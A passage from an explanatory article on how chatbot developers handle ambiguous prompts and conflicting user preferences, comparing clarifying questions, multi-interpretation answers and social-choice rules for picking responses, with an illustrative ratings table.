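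One solution is to ask the user. This makes sense when a prompt has several meanings or when the user can settle the matter in a few words. But answering questions takes the user's time, and few people would want to specify their preferred length and format before every response. Current evaluation methods may also discourage chatbots from asking. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score responses to underspecified prompts, those covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those asking for clarification averaged 6.94. These scores measure the judge's preferences, which may differ from those of users.

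A chatbot can also cover several possibilities in one response, such as by giving both dates for Malaysian independence and explaining the difference. But this makes the response longer, and length is the most common cause of disagreement. To limit the length, the chatbot could begin with a short answer and offer more detail. Covering several possibilities doesn't work when people disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse a request, because it can't both fulfill the request and refuse it.

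When neither approach works, the developer has to decide how to weigh different people's preferences. Suppose 60% of users like detail and 40% like brevity, and each group rates three possible necklace answers from 0 to 10:

| Response | Rating from the 60% | Rating from the 40% | Average across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long numbered list | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| One-line answer followed by a list | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
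| Short paragraph | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The long list is the majority's favorite, the one-line answer with a list has the highest average, and the short paragraph leaves the less satisfied group best off. All three rules for choosing a response are defensible. With Fang and colleagues' model, a developer can similarly select responses by a low percentile of their predicted rewards instead of the mean, which favors responses that few people dislike.

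Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences, and Chua and colleagues cite research in the field that treats the choice of rule as a value judgment. A developer can make that judgment openly by publishing the rule and showing how the results would differ under another one. That comparison requires data that preserve the differences between people. If a developer records only which response won the majority vote, nobody can later work out which one had the highest average rating or was most acceptable to the minority.
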